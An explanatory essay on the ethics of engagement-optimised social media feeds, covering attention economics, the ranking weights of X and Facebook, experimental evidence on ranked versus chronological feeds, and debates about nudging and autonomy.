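# The ethics of engagement-optimised feeds: attention, nudging, addiction and autonomy

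## How does an engagement-optimised feed turn attention into money?

In an engagement-optimised feed, software called a recommender system selects and orders posts or videos for each user, favouring those the user is most likely to respond to. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X all run such feeds. The system measures engagement, which means watching, clicking, liking, commenting, sharing and returning. The older alternative, the chronological feed, shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first, without predicting how the user will respond.

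Most of these platforms charge users little or nothing and earn their money from advertisers, who pay for a place in the feed. The companies therefore have a direct interest in how long people stay and how often they come back. Philosophers, psychologists, courts and legislators disagree about whether that interest leads the companies to wrong their users, and much of the disagreement depends on how the feeds work.

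### Attention as the scarce good

In a 1971 essay, Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it. "A wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", he wrote, so somebody has to decide how to divide the attention available. He compared this to the way a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce. Simon also argued that most of the cost of information falls on the reader rather than the publisher, and suggested that friends include their reading time when working out what the *New York Times* cost them. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) excerpts the essay at length.

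Simon concluded from this that an information system relieves people only if it takes in more information than it puts out, and that designers should aim to reduce the time people spend receiving information. Modern feeds do filter, and X's reduces a few thousand candidate posts to a few dozen. But the company running the feed earns more when people spend longer on it, so its incentive is close to the opposite of Simon's aim.

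The phrase "attention economy" owes much of its popularity to *The Attention Economy and the Net* (Goldhaber, 1997), which argued that conventional economics could not explain the growth of the internet. Information was already in vast oversupply, so the desire for more of it could hardly be driving that growth. Goldhaber argued that people were instead seeking attention, which speakers receive when they share information. Because each person has limited attention to give but can receive any amount, the result is a few stars and many fans. Goldhaber added that someone who has an audience's attention can direct it to a third party, as a speaker does by introducing a guest.

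Advertising depends on that last possibility. The legal scholar Tim Wu traced its history in *The Attention Merchants* (2016), beginning with the *New York Sun*, which Benjamin Day launched in 1833 at a penny a copy. The penny did not cover the cost of the paper, so Day made up the difference by selling advertisers access to his readers. Wu follows the same business model through radio and television to the web. Feeds added personalisation and measurement, whereas a newspaper printed one front page for everybody and learned very little about who had read which column.

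### Who pays whom

In the attention economy, users give platforms their attention in return for media and services, and advertisers pay the platforms for access to that attention. No money passes between user and platform. White (2024), in *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, adopts a similar definition from the philosophers Castro and Pham, in which consumers give "their literal attention in exchange for a service", but adds that it may be just as accurate to say that they give their data. Feeds collect both. The record of what a user watched helps the platform choose the next post and helps advertisers choose whom to reach.

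Advertising makes up over 80% of Google's annual revenue and 90% of Meta's, according to White, who draws on a 2020 book by Tim Hwang. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of Facebook's internal documents, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported that selling user attention brought in nearly all of the company's $86 billion revenue in 2020, and that the News Feed took up most of the time that almost three billion users spent on the platform.

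An example with invented figures shows why ranking matters to this income. Suppose a platform places one advert after every ten posts and charges $5 per thousand views. A user who scrolls through 200 posts a day sees 20 adverts and brings in ten cents. If better ranking keeps that user scrolling for another 50 posts, the company earns two and a half cents more, or $2.5 million a day across 100 million users.

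Hwang thinks most targeted adverts do not work. Many clicks are fraudulent or accidental, and most people who see an advert buy nothing because of it. White uses this to argue against the idea that platforms control their users. It is a good reason not to infer persuasive power from revenue. But a platform can collect its fee for a view or a click whether or not the advert sells anything, so weak adverts do not show that the feed fails to hold attention.

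### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

X has published much of the code behind its main feed, For You, so the feed is a convenient example of how a ranking system works.

The system first gathers candidate posts. According to X (2026), these come mainly from accounts the user follows, whose recent posts are collected, and from the rest of the platform. For posts from the rest of the platform, one part of a model turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another part does the same for every post, and the software retrieves the posts whose numbers most closely match the user's. It then discards duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

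Next, a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, uses the user's past engagement to estimate how likely they are to like, reply to, repost, open or report each remaining post, and to follow or mute its author. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's walk-through of the August 2026 code, counts about sixty predictions for every post, including how many seconds the user will spend looking at it.

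Sixty numbers do not yet make an order, so the system combines them:

score = sum over actions of (weight × predicted probability)

The company chooses the weights. Actions it wants more of get positive ones, while muting, blocking and reporting get negative ones.

A small example shows how much depends on that choice. Post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment. Post B has a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a comment. Give a like a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 10, and the scores are:

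- A: (1 × 0.10) + (10 × 0.01) = 0.20
- B: (1 × 0.04) + (10 × 0.05) = 0.54

B goes on top. If both weights are set to 1 instead, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.09, so A goes on top. The user, the posts and the predictions are the same in both cases. The order flips when a comment counts for one and a half likes, and no fact about the user determines whether a comment should count for more or less than that.

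After scoring the posts, the software adjusts some scores and sorts the posts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that X multiplied the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75, and cut the second post by any one author to 62.5% of its score and the third to 43.75%. Fifty posts remained after sorting, and 35 were shown to the user. X's software also separated posts that advertisers would accept next to their adverts from posts they would not, and could rearrange the ranked list so that every advert appeared beside suitable material.

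In the last step, the system adds what the user does with the 35 posts to the history from which the model makes its next predictions. But it collects responses only to posts it has shown, so it can easily miss something the user would have liked better. X's code can therefore lift a little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth place to give it a chance to gather reactions.

Experimental evidence suggests that ranking of this kind raises engagement. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active X users in the United States to an algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Those with the algorithmic feed engaged more with the platform, according to the press summary from Nature Asia (2026). The experiment predates the transformer-based system, so it did not test the current version.

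### How Facebook set its weights in 2018

The best-documented choice of weights is the one Facebook made in January 2018, when it reorganised its News Feed around a measure it called "meaningful social interactions". Likes, comments and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually leave. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as a sacrifice for users' well-being and predicted that time on the site would fall. Hagey and Horwitz found both concern for well-being and fear of losing users in the company's internal documents. In one training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and of the business risk that people would leave an app that was bad for them.

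Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (2021) gives the fullest account of Facebook's points system. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text 5, a reply to an event invitation 15, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare 30. A comment counted as significant if it had at least five words or so. Facebook then multiplied the total according to how close the two people were: by 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers. A significant comment from a stranger was therefore worth 9 points.

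Facebook produced these numbers with little more than a month's work. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful, and learned that who responded mattered more to them than the type of response. It also used experiments in which some users' posts had received extra likes or comments to predict how many more posts those users would write. Users of these feeds are most of the suppliers of material as well as the audience, so a comment was valuable to Facebook both for the commenter's attention and for encouraging someone else to post more.

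The change worked as a business decision. Tests in August 2018 showed that comments were falling more slowly and that, for the most part, more people were using Facebook each day. The documents give mixed evidence on time spent. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but according to a 2019 research note that Metz describes, the change increased the time people spent looking at the News Feed.

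The weights also changed what people published. One Polish party's social media team told Facebook that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the new ranking. That is the party's own estimate, and parties have reasons to blame the platform, but Facebook's data scientists reached a similar view from internal data. When staff proposed removing a boost for posts likely to be reshared through long chains, Zuckerberg was open to testing this but, by one employee's account, would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact" (MSI was the new measure). Facebook denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, and a spokeswoman told Metz that the formula had never been a "sea change" because the company had already counted likes, comments and shares. Facebook kept revising the weights, and in 2020 it planned to cut the angry reaction's weight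 to zero.

### What X has disclosed since

The most detailed recent disclosures come from X. Its owner, Elon Musk, promised in January 2026 to publish the ranking code and release it again every four weeks. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) dates the first release to 20 January. X released a fuller version in May and another, with the weights, in August. Musk had made a similar promise in 2023, when the company was still called Twitter, but Social Media Today notes that it published only part of the code and did not keep it up to date.

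*X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) gives the August weights as about 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, a quote or a share by private message, 4 for following the author, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports a reading of the 2023 code in which a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, so the table sets a like at 1 throughout.

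| Action | Facebook, 2018 | Twitter, March 2023 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repost, or reshare without text | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Reply, or "significant" comment | 30 | 54 | 10 |
| Copying the link | not given | not given | 40 |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because Facebook's points measured interactions between people, whereas the figures for Twitter and X multiply predictions. X's formula uses the chance that a particular viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports the post has received. Some users missed this, divided the weight of a report (−234) by that of a like (0.5), and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. In fact, a 10% chance of a like adds 0.05 to the score, and a chance of a report of about 1 in 4,700 cancels that. Reports are rare, and X gives rare actions large weights partly so that they have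 a noticeable effect on the score. A high weight therefore does not purely reflect how much the company values something.

X's formula gives far more weight to active responses than to viewing time, even though viewing is a large part of what advertisers buy. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* puts the weight of each predicted second of viewing at 0.004, so 125 seconds add as much as a like that is certain to happen. Presumably the company expects people who reply and share to come back and bring others.

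The weights X gives to user actions change over time. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of the code released in early December 2026, Mick reports a weight of 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for a tap on "not interested", which was −43.2 in August. The penalty nevertheless fell slightly when measured in likes, from about 86 to 79, because the weight of a like rose by a larger proportion. Mick also found labels for posts that fish for replies, and a note in which X says that predicted replies do not count towards such a post's score. Mick could not confirm that this rule is in force because one switch is missing from the public code.

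Publishing a feed's code makes it only partly transparent. Gregor Wiedemann, in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, judged X's transformer-based code less transparent than it first appears. Earlier versions revealed a preference for Musk's own posts. In the newer version, a trained model controls which posts are selected, and readers can see from the published weights how much a predicted reply counts in the ranking but not why the model predicts one.

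### What the interface adds

Ranking determines which item comes next. Other features affect whether there is a next item and when the user opens the app again.

Infinite scroll loads new posts before the user reaches the bottom of the screen, so the feed has no natural place to stop. Autoplay starts the next video unless the user prevents it, so viewing continues by default. This also makes viewing data harder to interpret, because a video that started by itself is weaker evidence of a choice than one the user clicked. A notification that somebody has replied, or merely that a friend has posted, can prompt a user who has left to start an unplanned session. Streaks discourage users from staying away, and they work without a recommender system or interesting content. Snapchat, for example, counts the consecutive days on which two friends have sent each other pictures, and one missed day can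 erase a count of several hundred.

These features and the ranking reinforce each other. An extra session gives the system more responses to learn from, and a well-ranked feed makes a user who opened a notification more likely to still be scrolling ten minutes later.

### Three charges against the feeds

If someone means to go to bed at eleven but watches videos until one, their behaviour suggests they wanted to watch the videos. Economists call this their revealed preference. Their considered preference, which is what they want on reflection, was to sleep. A score built from predicted behaviour contains a great deal of information about revealed preferences. It reflects considered preferences only when people show them in their behaviour, such as by tapping "not interested", or when the company asks about them, as X sometimes does with a survey in the feed. The gap between the two kinds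 of preference bears on autonomy, which means governing one's life by desires and reasons that are one's own.

Critics make three different charges against engagement-optimised feeds, and evidence for one may not support the others. One is manipulation, the charge that the feeds influence people by bypassing or subverting their reasoning. Because this charge is about how the influence works, it could be true even of a feed that nobody used for more than ten minutes a day.

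The charge of exploiting compulsion is that companies profit when people repeatedly try and fail to limit their use. A company can do this without hiding anything. A user may understand infinite scroll and still be unable to stop, just as a smoker who knows all about nicotine may be unable to quit.

Other critics think companies should not buy and sell attention at all, or at least not on the present terms, because of the nature of attention, what the trade does to people, or users' weak bargaining position. Some versions of this objection would apply even to a feed whose users knew exactly how it worked and could stop using it whenever they liked.

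## Do people want what the feed shows them?

The platforms' best defence against all three charges is that people choose what they watch. Nobody has to open TikTok, and a user who dislikes a video can swipe it away. If people stay for an hour, the simplest explanation is that they found it worthwhile. On this view, engagement is an excellent measure of value because it records what millions of people do with their own time, and a ranking system that raises engagement is showing them things they like better. A critic who disagrees has to explain how they know better than users what users want.

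Users can also often switch off the ranking, but most do not. In the summer of 2023, X's chronological feed was one tab away, yet 76% of the active American users recruited for *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) were using the algorithmic feed. This is weaker evidence of preference than it seems, because the algorithmic feed was the default and only the 24% on the chronological feed had certainly made a choice.

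The defence claims both that people want to spend as much time on the feed as they do and that they want to see what it shows them. Someone can enjoy every video in a two-hour session and still wish they had stopped after twenty minutes. Someone else can spend as long as they meant to and wish fewer of the posts had been about politics. Engagement could be a good guide to how long people want to spend but a bad guide to what they want to see, or the reverse.

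### An impulsive self and a reflective self

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a mathematical model that bears mainly on the claim about time. They start with the example of a party guest who eats nearly all the potato chips in a bowl, leaving the host to decide whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that somebody will move the bowl out of reach. The host cannot tell which from the nearly empty bowl, and even a kind host will make things worse by guessing wrong.

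Kleinberg and colleagues model a company that wants only to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. Any harm in the model therefore comes from misreading behaviour, not from greed or advertising.

In the model, a user sees one item after another, and an impulsive self and a reflective self share control of the scrolling. After each item, the impulsive self goes straight on to the next with probability p, called "moreishness" in the paper. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stop.

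Suppose someone follows a friend's link to a short video and ends up in the app without having decided to start a session. Each video is worth 1 to the reflective self but takes up time worth 1.5, so the reflective self will stop at the first opportunity, which comes after 1/(1 − p) videos on average. If p is 0.5, the session lasts two videos and the user loses 1. Raising p to 0.9 increases engagement fivefold, to ten videos, but also increases the user's loss to 5.

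This simple case cannot explain why people open the app by themselves every morning. In the full model the reflective self also decides whether to start, and it foresees what the impulsive self will do, so it would never open an app on which every item cost more than it was worth. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore let the items be worthwhile at first. Each has an average value v and costs W, which is what the user could have gained by spending the time elsewhere. After each item there is a probability q that the reflective self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, but the session goes on until the impulsive self lets go. On average:

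items seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first part covers the items the user wanted and the second covers the overrun. If v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, the user wants five items.

| Moreishness (p) | Items seen | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stops opening the app) | 0 |

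Engagement peaks at ten items, the point at which the user gains nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens when only moreishness varies. If a company kept adjusting its feed to lengthen sessions, they would grow steadily longer until its users suddenly quit. The paper compares this sudden exit to going "cold turkey", and notes that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

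Longer sessions can also mean that users are better off. If q rises from 0.8 to 0.875 for the user with p at 0.5, they want eight items instead of five. They now see nine items, as many as the user with p at 0.8, but get a net value of 7, compared with 1 for that user. The company can't tell the two users apart by session length.

Moreish content is not always bad for people, either. If the videos that hook users are also more enjoyable, making content more moreish can leave users better off, up to a point. Engagement can also be a misleading measure of value even when users have perfect self-control. For example, a long series of instructional videos keeps people watching for longer than a short one that would have solved their problem. Kleinberg and colleagues show that whenever the most engaging content differs from the most valuable, it is either more moreish or, like the long series,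 sustains interest for longer while giving less value per item. If none of the content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement serves users nearly as well as possible.

The model partly supports the defence. Nobody in it keeps using an app that makes them worse off on balance, so regular use is evidence that the app does its users more good than harm. But this holds only if users correctly predict their own lapses. With the values in the table, a user who believes p is 0.5 when it is really 0.9 expects to gain 4 from each session but loses 4, and will keep coming back. Experiments on self-control can test how well people predict their own use.

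A defender of the platforms might also object to the model's assumption that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. They might ask why the person who planned to be asleep by eleven should outrank the person enjoying the videos at midnight. One answer is that the impulsive self in the model reacts to one item at a time, while the reflective self considers the evening as a whole. The reflective self can count the pleasure of the videos as part of their value, so favouring its preferences does not mean dismissing that pleasure.

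### What Twitter users said about their tweets

Twitter's internal experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked whether people also preferred the posts the ranked feed showed them.

In February 2023 the team recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had selected for each person, covering the screen while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they reported what emotions the author expressed, how it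 made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Comparing the two sets of tweets helps separate the algorithm's influence from the user's. A person who follows angry people will see angry tweets in either feed. If the ranked feed is angrier, the choice of accounts cannot fully explain the difference.

The ranked tweets were a good deal angrier than the chronological ones. The table shows how the two differed, using figures from Milli and colleagues' 2023 preprint. Differences are given in standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers vary. By convention, researchers call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium.

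| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations, and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents.

Overall, readers wanted the ranked feed's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, and the ranked tweets made them a little happier as well as angrier, so these results do not show that people dislike the ranked feed. But a gain of 0.06 over simply showing the newest tweets is tiny for a system that has so many to choose from. The algorithm did worse than chronological order on political tweets, so the claim about content fails for those and is only barely supported for the rest.

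The audit's participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. They judged every tweet they were shown, whereas someone scrolling would skip many. The audit also captured only one moment in each person's use of the site.

### Ranked and chronological feeds in the field

Field experiments that change people's feeds for weeks or months can show what happens when the ranking is removed. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early experiment, which moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. These users spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil language on Facebook. Their political attitudes did not detectably change.

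The fall in time spent fits the platforms' defence and Kleinberg and colleagues' model equally well, because people may leave a feed sooner either when it gets worse or when it is less moreish. The chronological feed also showed more untrustworthy content, which is a reason not to treat it as the feed people would choose on reflection. It is a convenient baseline, but it has other faults, such as giving the most space to whoever posts most often.

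Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X also measured users' well-being. Among users who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Switching in the other direction lowered it by 0.06, which could be due to chance. Neither switch had a significant effect on well-being. If people enjoyed the ranked feed much more, some sign of it might have appeared over the seven weeks, but questions about life satisfaction are not a sensitive way to detect an improvement in one app.

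The same experiment suggests that the accounts people follow may not simply reflect their own deliberate choices. Users who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists. As a result, even their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of users who had stayed on the chronological feed. Earlier ranking may also have influenced which tweets appeared in the chronological feeds in the Twitter audit.

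Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment by William Brady and colleagues on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. They built their own because X and Meta can change their algorithms mid-study without telling anyone. For eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, 2,000 American users had either a feed ranked by predicted engagement, a chronological feed, or a feed that pushed down toxic posts and the most prolific posters. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement-ranked feed raised moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, but its users did not post, like or share significantly more. After the election, people whose feed pushed down toxic posts said they enjoyed Bluesky more than those with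 the engagement-ranked feed did.

The feed built to predict engagement delivered more outrage without improving people's experience, which counts against the defence that feeds show people what they want. But Bluesky's users lean left, and an engagement model built by academics may be a poor approximation of one that a large company has been tuning for a decade.

A more civil feed does not reliably please people either. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives, which promoted, for example, reliable news or posts likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats. A browser extension rearranged what they saw on Facebook, Reddit and X over about six months. On average, the alternatives cut active use by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and raised it by 0.32 on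 X. People given the alternatives also reported slightly fewer good experiences than those who kept their usual feeds.

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) could give the platforms more support. It reports an experiment in India with 8 million users of a TikTok-like platform, in which random posts replaced ranked ones.

Exposure to toxic posts fell by 27%, mainly because the people most interested in such posts used the platform less. When these people came across toxic posts, they engaged with them more than before. The ranking had apparently been meeting a demand that users already had by the time the experiment began.

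### Whether to believe the surveys

A defender of the platforms can also object that the Twitter audit relies on asking people what they want, and people may describe the tastes they wish they had. Someone might tell a researcher that they want more reporting on climate policy and then scroll past every such article for a year. People may also give the answers they think the researcher wants, a problem psychologists call demand characteristics. As Milli and colleagues acknowledge, economists have traditionally trusted behaviour over answers for reasons like these.

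However, the answers in the audit do not look much like attempts to make a good impression. The researchers made a new feed for each person from the ten tweets they most wanted, out of roughly twenty they had rated. It was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, though people trying to appear open-minded would presumably have rejected those too.

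A more serious weakness is that the survey asked about one tweet at a time. Someone can sincerely say yes to each of fifty tweets without wanting to spend an hour reading them. The answers are evidence about which tweets people want to see, but they provide almost none about how long people want to spend reading, so a feed ranked by them could keep people up just as late.

A wishful answer about what someone wants to see can still be partly true. A man who asks for long articles and then watches stunt videos has predicted his clicks badly, but he may have accurately described how he would like to spend his evenings. That wish is as much a part of his considered preferences as his enjoyment of the stunts is.

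### When behaviour is good evidence

Some actions reflect people's values much better than others do. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the stated values of 715 American X users with the values expressed in their feeds, using a standard list of 19 that includes caring, tradition and societal security. On a scale from −1 to 1, posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well (0.30), while the values that X's ranking favoured were slightly opposed to theirs (−0.15).

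Replies may partly explain the mismatch between X's ranking and users' values. The posts people liked or reposted fitted their values, with scores between 0.22 and 0.41. For the posts they replied to, the score was only 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats. People often reply to a post because they think it is wrong, yet X's formula gives a reply far more weight than a like. A user who argues with a post can therefore receive more posts like it. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this explanation directly, and their records of likes, reposts and replies came from only 149 people. When they repeated the study, the mismatch remained for Democrats but not for Republicans.

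Viewing time is weak evidence of what people want when the interface has removed the points at which they would decide whether to continue. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways a company could find out how much viewing is impulsive. It could insert a pause into the feed. If many users leave at once, impulse was probably keeping them there, whereas users who carry on probably wanted to. It could compare the length of sessions with the number of people who open the app, since a change that lengthens sessions but drives some users away suggests that the feed is feeding an impulse rather than offering something people value. Or it could switch on autoplay and see which videos gain views. If viewing of celebrity gossip jumps and viewing of science videos hardly changes, the gossip is harder to stop watching.

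Behaviour is better evidence of what people want when they have had a chance to think, know roughly what they will get and could easily do something else. A person who searches for a video about mending a tap, watches it and closes the app has shown fairly clearly what they wanted. Someone watching their thirtieth autoplayed clip at one in the morning has shown much less. A formula like X's still gives each predicted second of viewing the same weight in both cases.

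## Is a personalised feed a nudge?

When autoplay is on, people who do nothing keep watching. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this kind of influence famous in their 2008 book *Nudge*, where they called the way options are presented "choice architecture". A cafeteria manager who puts the fruit in front of the chocolate cake is a choice architect, and so is a company that decides whether autoplay is on by default.

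Thaler and Sunstein defended nudging as a way to help people without taking away their freedom. If feeds are nudges, platforms might be able to use the same defence.

### Autoplay and the two conditions

*Finding the 'nudge' in hypernudge* (Mills, 2022) quotes Thaler and Sunstein's definition of a nudge as "any aspect of choice architecture that alters people's behaviour in a predictable way" without forbidding anything or greatly changing economic incentives. A nudge must also be "easy and cheap to avoid". Nudges can include warnings and reminders, but not taxes or fines.

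The second condition concerns the purpose of the nudge. Sunstein (2016), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, describes a central goal of nudging as making choosers better off "as judged by themselves". This goal is part of the case for nudging, not the definition, so an influence can be a nudge without serving it. As an article in The New York Review of Books pointed out, salesmen and retailers nudge people all the time to benefit themselves.

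Autoplay seems to meet the first condition, since it forbids nothing, charges nothing, and takes only a tap or two to stop. It is less clear that everyone finds it easy to avoid. The philosophers Barton and Grüne-Yanoff discuss a test on which an influence leaves people in control if they could easily avoid doing what it encourages when they don't want to do it. Autoplay passes this test for a viewer who decides to stop and taps the screen. Someone who has meant to stop for the last six videos would need no more physical effort, but they keep failing to make the tap, so autoplay is not easy for them to avoid.

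Barton and Grüne-Yanoff also mention a rival view that nudges should be easy to reverse rather than easy to avoid. Autoplay does worse by this standard, because viewers cannot get back the sleep they lose to it, whereas employees enrolled in a pension by default can leave it later.

Whether autoplay meets the second condition depends on the viewer. Someone working through a lecture course is glad not to have to reach for the phone, but someone who meant to be asleep by eleven is worse off by their own judgement. The default is the same for both, and a company that sets it to increase viewing has no particular reason to care which of them it helps.

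Sunstein reports a survey of 952 people in Sweden and the United States in which about three-quarters of the Americans accepted a cafeteria that put healthy food at eye level. Fewer than half accepted a rule that made everyone an organ donor unless they opted out, or a carbon charge added automatically to air fares. Sunstein's explanation is that people object when a choice architect uses their inertia or inattention against them. The survey did not cover autoplay, but autoplay also uses viewers' inertia against them when they would rather stop.

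Some critics think "as judged by themselves" is too unclear to be a useful standard. Hausman (2022) argues in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* that people lack the stable preferences the standard requires. Sunstein admits there are hard cases, such as people who want one thing when hungry and another when full. He thinks these doubts matter much less when people are harming themselves, know it, and wish they could stop. The standard is therefore clear for a viewer who has tried all week to go to bed earlier, but not for someone who has no view on how long they want to watch.

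### Yeung's hypernudge

The fruit in the cafeteria is in the same place for every customer. In *‘Hypernudge’* (2016), the legal scholar Karen Yeung argues that data have made a much stronger kind of nudging possible. She compares a speed hump with Google Maps. The hump slows an ambulance as much as a reckless driver. Google Maps tracks each car and the traffic around it, and if the driver ignores an instruction, it works out a new route and gives a new instruction.

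Yeung describes three kinds of feedback: what a user does changes what they see next, the company keeps the record and can use it for other purposes, and other users' behaviour changes each user's options. This makes the nudging personal and dynamic. It is also hard to see. When Yeung wrote, the average Facebook user had access to about 1,500 posts a day and looked at 300. The user could not tell from those 300 what the other 1,200 were or why they had ranked lower. One change to the ranking could also affect millions of people at once.

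Yeung gives several reasons why users' consent at sign-up is not enough to justify these practices. Hardly anybody reads the terms, and by one estimate, reading the privacy policies a person meets online would take 244 hours a year. A complete notice would overwhelm even an expert, but shortening it leaves out too much. The company often does not yet know what it will do with the data, so it cannot tell users what they are agreeing to.

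Yeung's example is an experiment in which Facebook altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 people to see whether the emotions in the posts they saw would affect what they wrote. Facebook said the users had consented by accepting its terms of service. Yeung thinks users could not reasonably have expected such an experiment, and doubts that Facebook had it in mind when it wrote the terms.

She also argues that agreeing to share data is different from agreeing to be deceived. If Facebook secretly ranked posts to help certain political candidates, a notice saying that the ranking was designed to make Facebook successful would not tell users enough to make this acceptable. A notice that named the real purpose might be enough, if people read it and kept using Facebook.

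This argument is strongest when a feed conceals something important. Yeung concedes that it is weaker against designs that simply keep people logged in. On the traditional liberal view, if a company discloses such a design and users consent, nobody has been wronged. Yeung rejects that view, arguing that technology shapes the people who are supposed to be consenting, and compares their consent to a compulsive gambler's. But the comparison fits only users who have lost control of their use, so it does not show that everyone else's consent is worthless.

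Yeung also quotes the philosopher Luc Bovens, who wrote that nudges "work best in the dark". But Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, combined the results of many studies in a meta-analysis and found that telling people about a nudge did not weaken its effect on their behaviour. If the same is true of feeds, they do not need secrecy to work, and a label saying "this feed is designed to keep you watching" may not help people much.

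### Mills's system of nudges

Mills thinks Yeung never made clear how a hypernudge differs from an ordinary nudge. Personalisation alone cannot be the difference, because ordinary nudges can be personalised too. One American scheme used a short script and an ordinary texting system to send students messages about their financial aid applications, tailored to how far each student had got. Mills instead defines hypernudges as "systems of nudges which change over time and in response to feedback". A speed hump has no further effect on a driver who has gone over it at full speed, whereas Google Maps keeps giving new instructions to a driver who ignores them.

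The test of whether a nudge is easy to avoid should cover the whole series of suggestions in a feed, as well as each one. A single suggested video passes because the user can swipe it away, but the system responds with another suggestion.

Suppose a user wants to stay off an app for the evening and can resist any one notification 95% of the time. If the notifications do not affect each other, the user's chance of resisting ten of them is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With thirty notifications, it is about 21%, so the user will probably open the app even though each notification is easy to ignore.

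Mills uses the term "burden of avoidance" for the effort of repeatedly refusing nudges. He agrees with the philosopher Marjolein Lanzing that people can escape a hypernudge only by leaving the service. That claim is too strong for X, where users can switch to a chronological feed, although switching does not stop notifications. It is more accurate for services where the ranked feed is most of the product. Leaving a service can also mean losing touch with friends.

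Mills describes two other burdens. Users have to understand a system that may use thousands of variables, and even if they could adjust the feed's weights, they would not know how the company measures something like "similarity" between posts. Users also have to put up with experiments. For example, TikTok sometimes shows people videos they may not like in order to learn more about them.

Yeung uses satellite navigation to explain hypernudging, while Sunstein treats it as a model of a good nudge because it helps people reach "their own preferred destination". Both descriptions are right, because the system uses data and constant adjustments to get drivers to a destination they entered themselves. In a feed, the company chooses what the ranking aims at. Users may influence which videos they see by liking and skipping, but they never asked for ninety minutes of viewing. Calling a feed a hypernudge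 therefore describes how it works without settling whether it wrongs anyone.

### Is any feed neutral?

Every feed has to put something first. Newest-first order favours people who post often, and alphabetical order would favour people whose names come early in the alphabet. Sunstein gives the example of television viewers, who are more likely to choose channel 2 or 3 than channel 150, even though switching takes almost no effort. In *The Ethics of Nudging* (2015), he concludes that it is pointless to object to nudging as such.

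If this is right, "the feed steers people" is a weak objection on its own, since a chronological feed does too. Critics have to say what is wrong with a particular way of steering.

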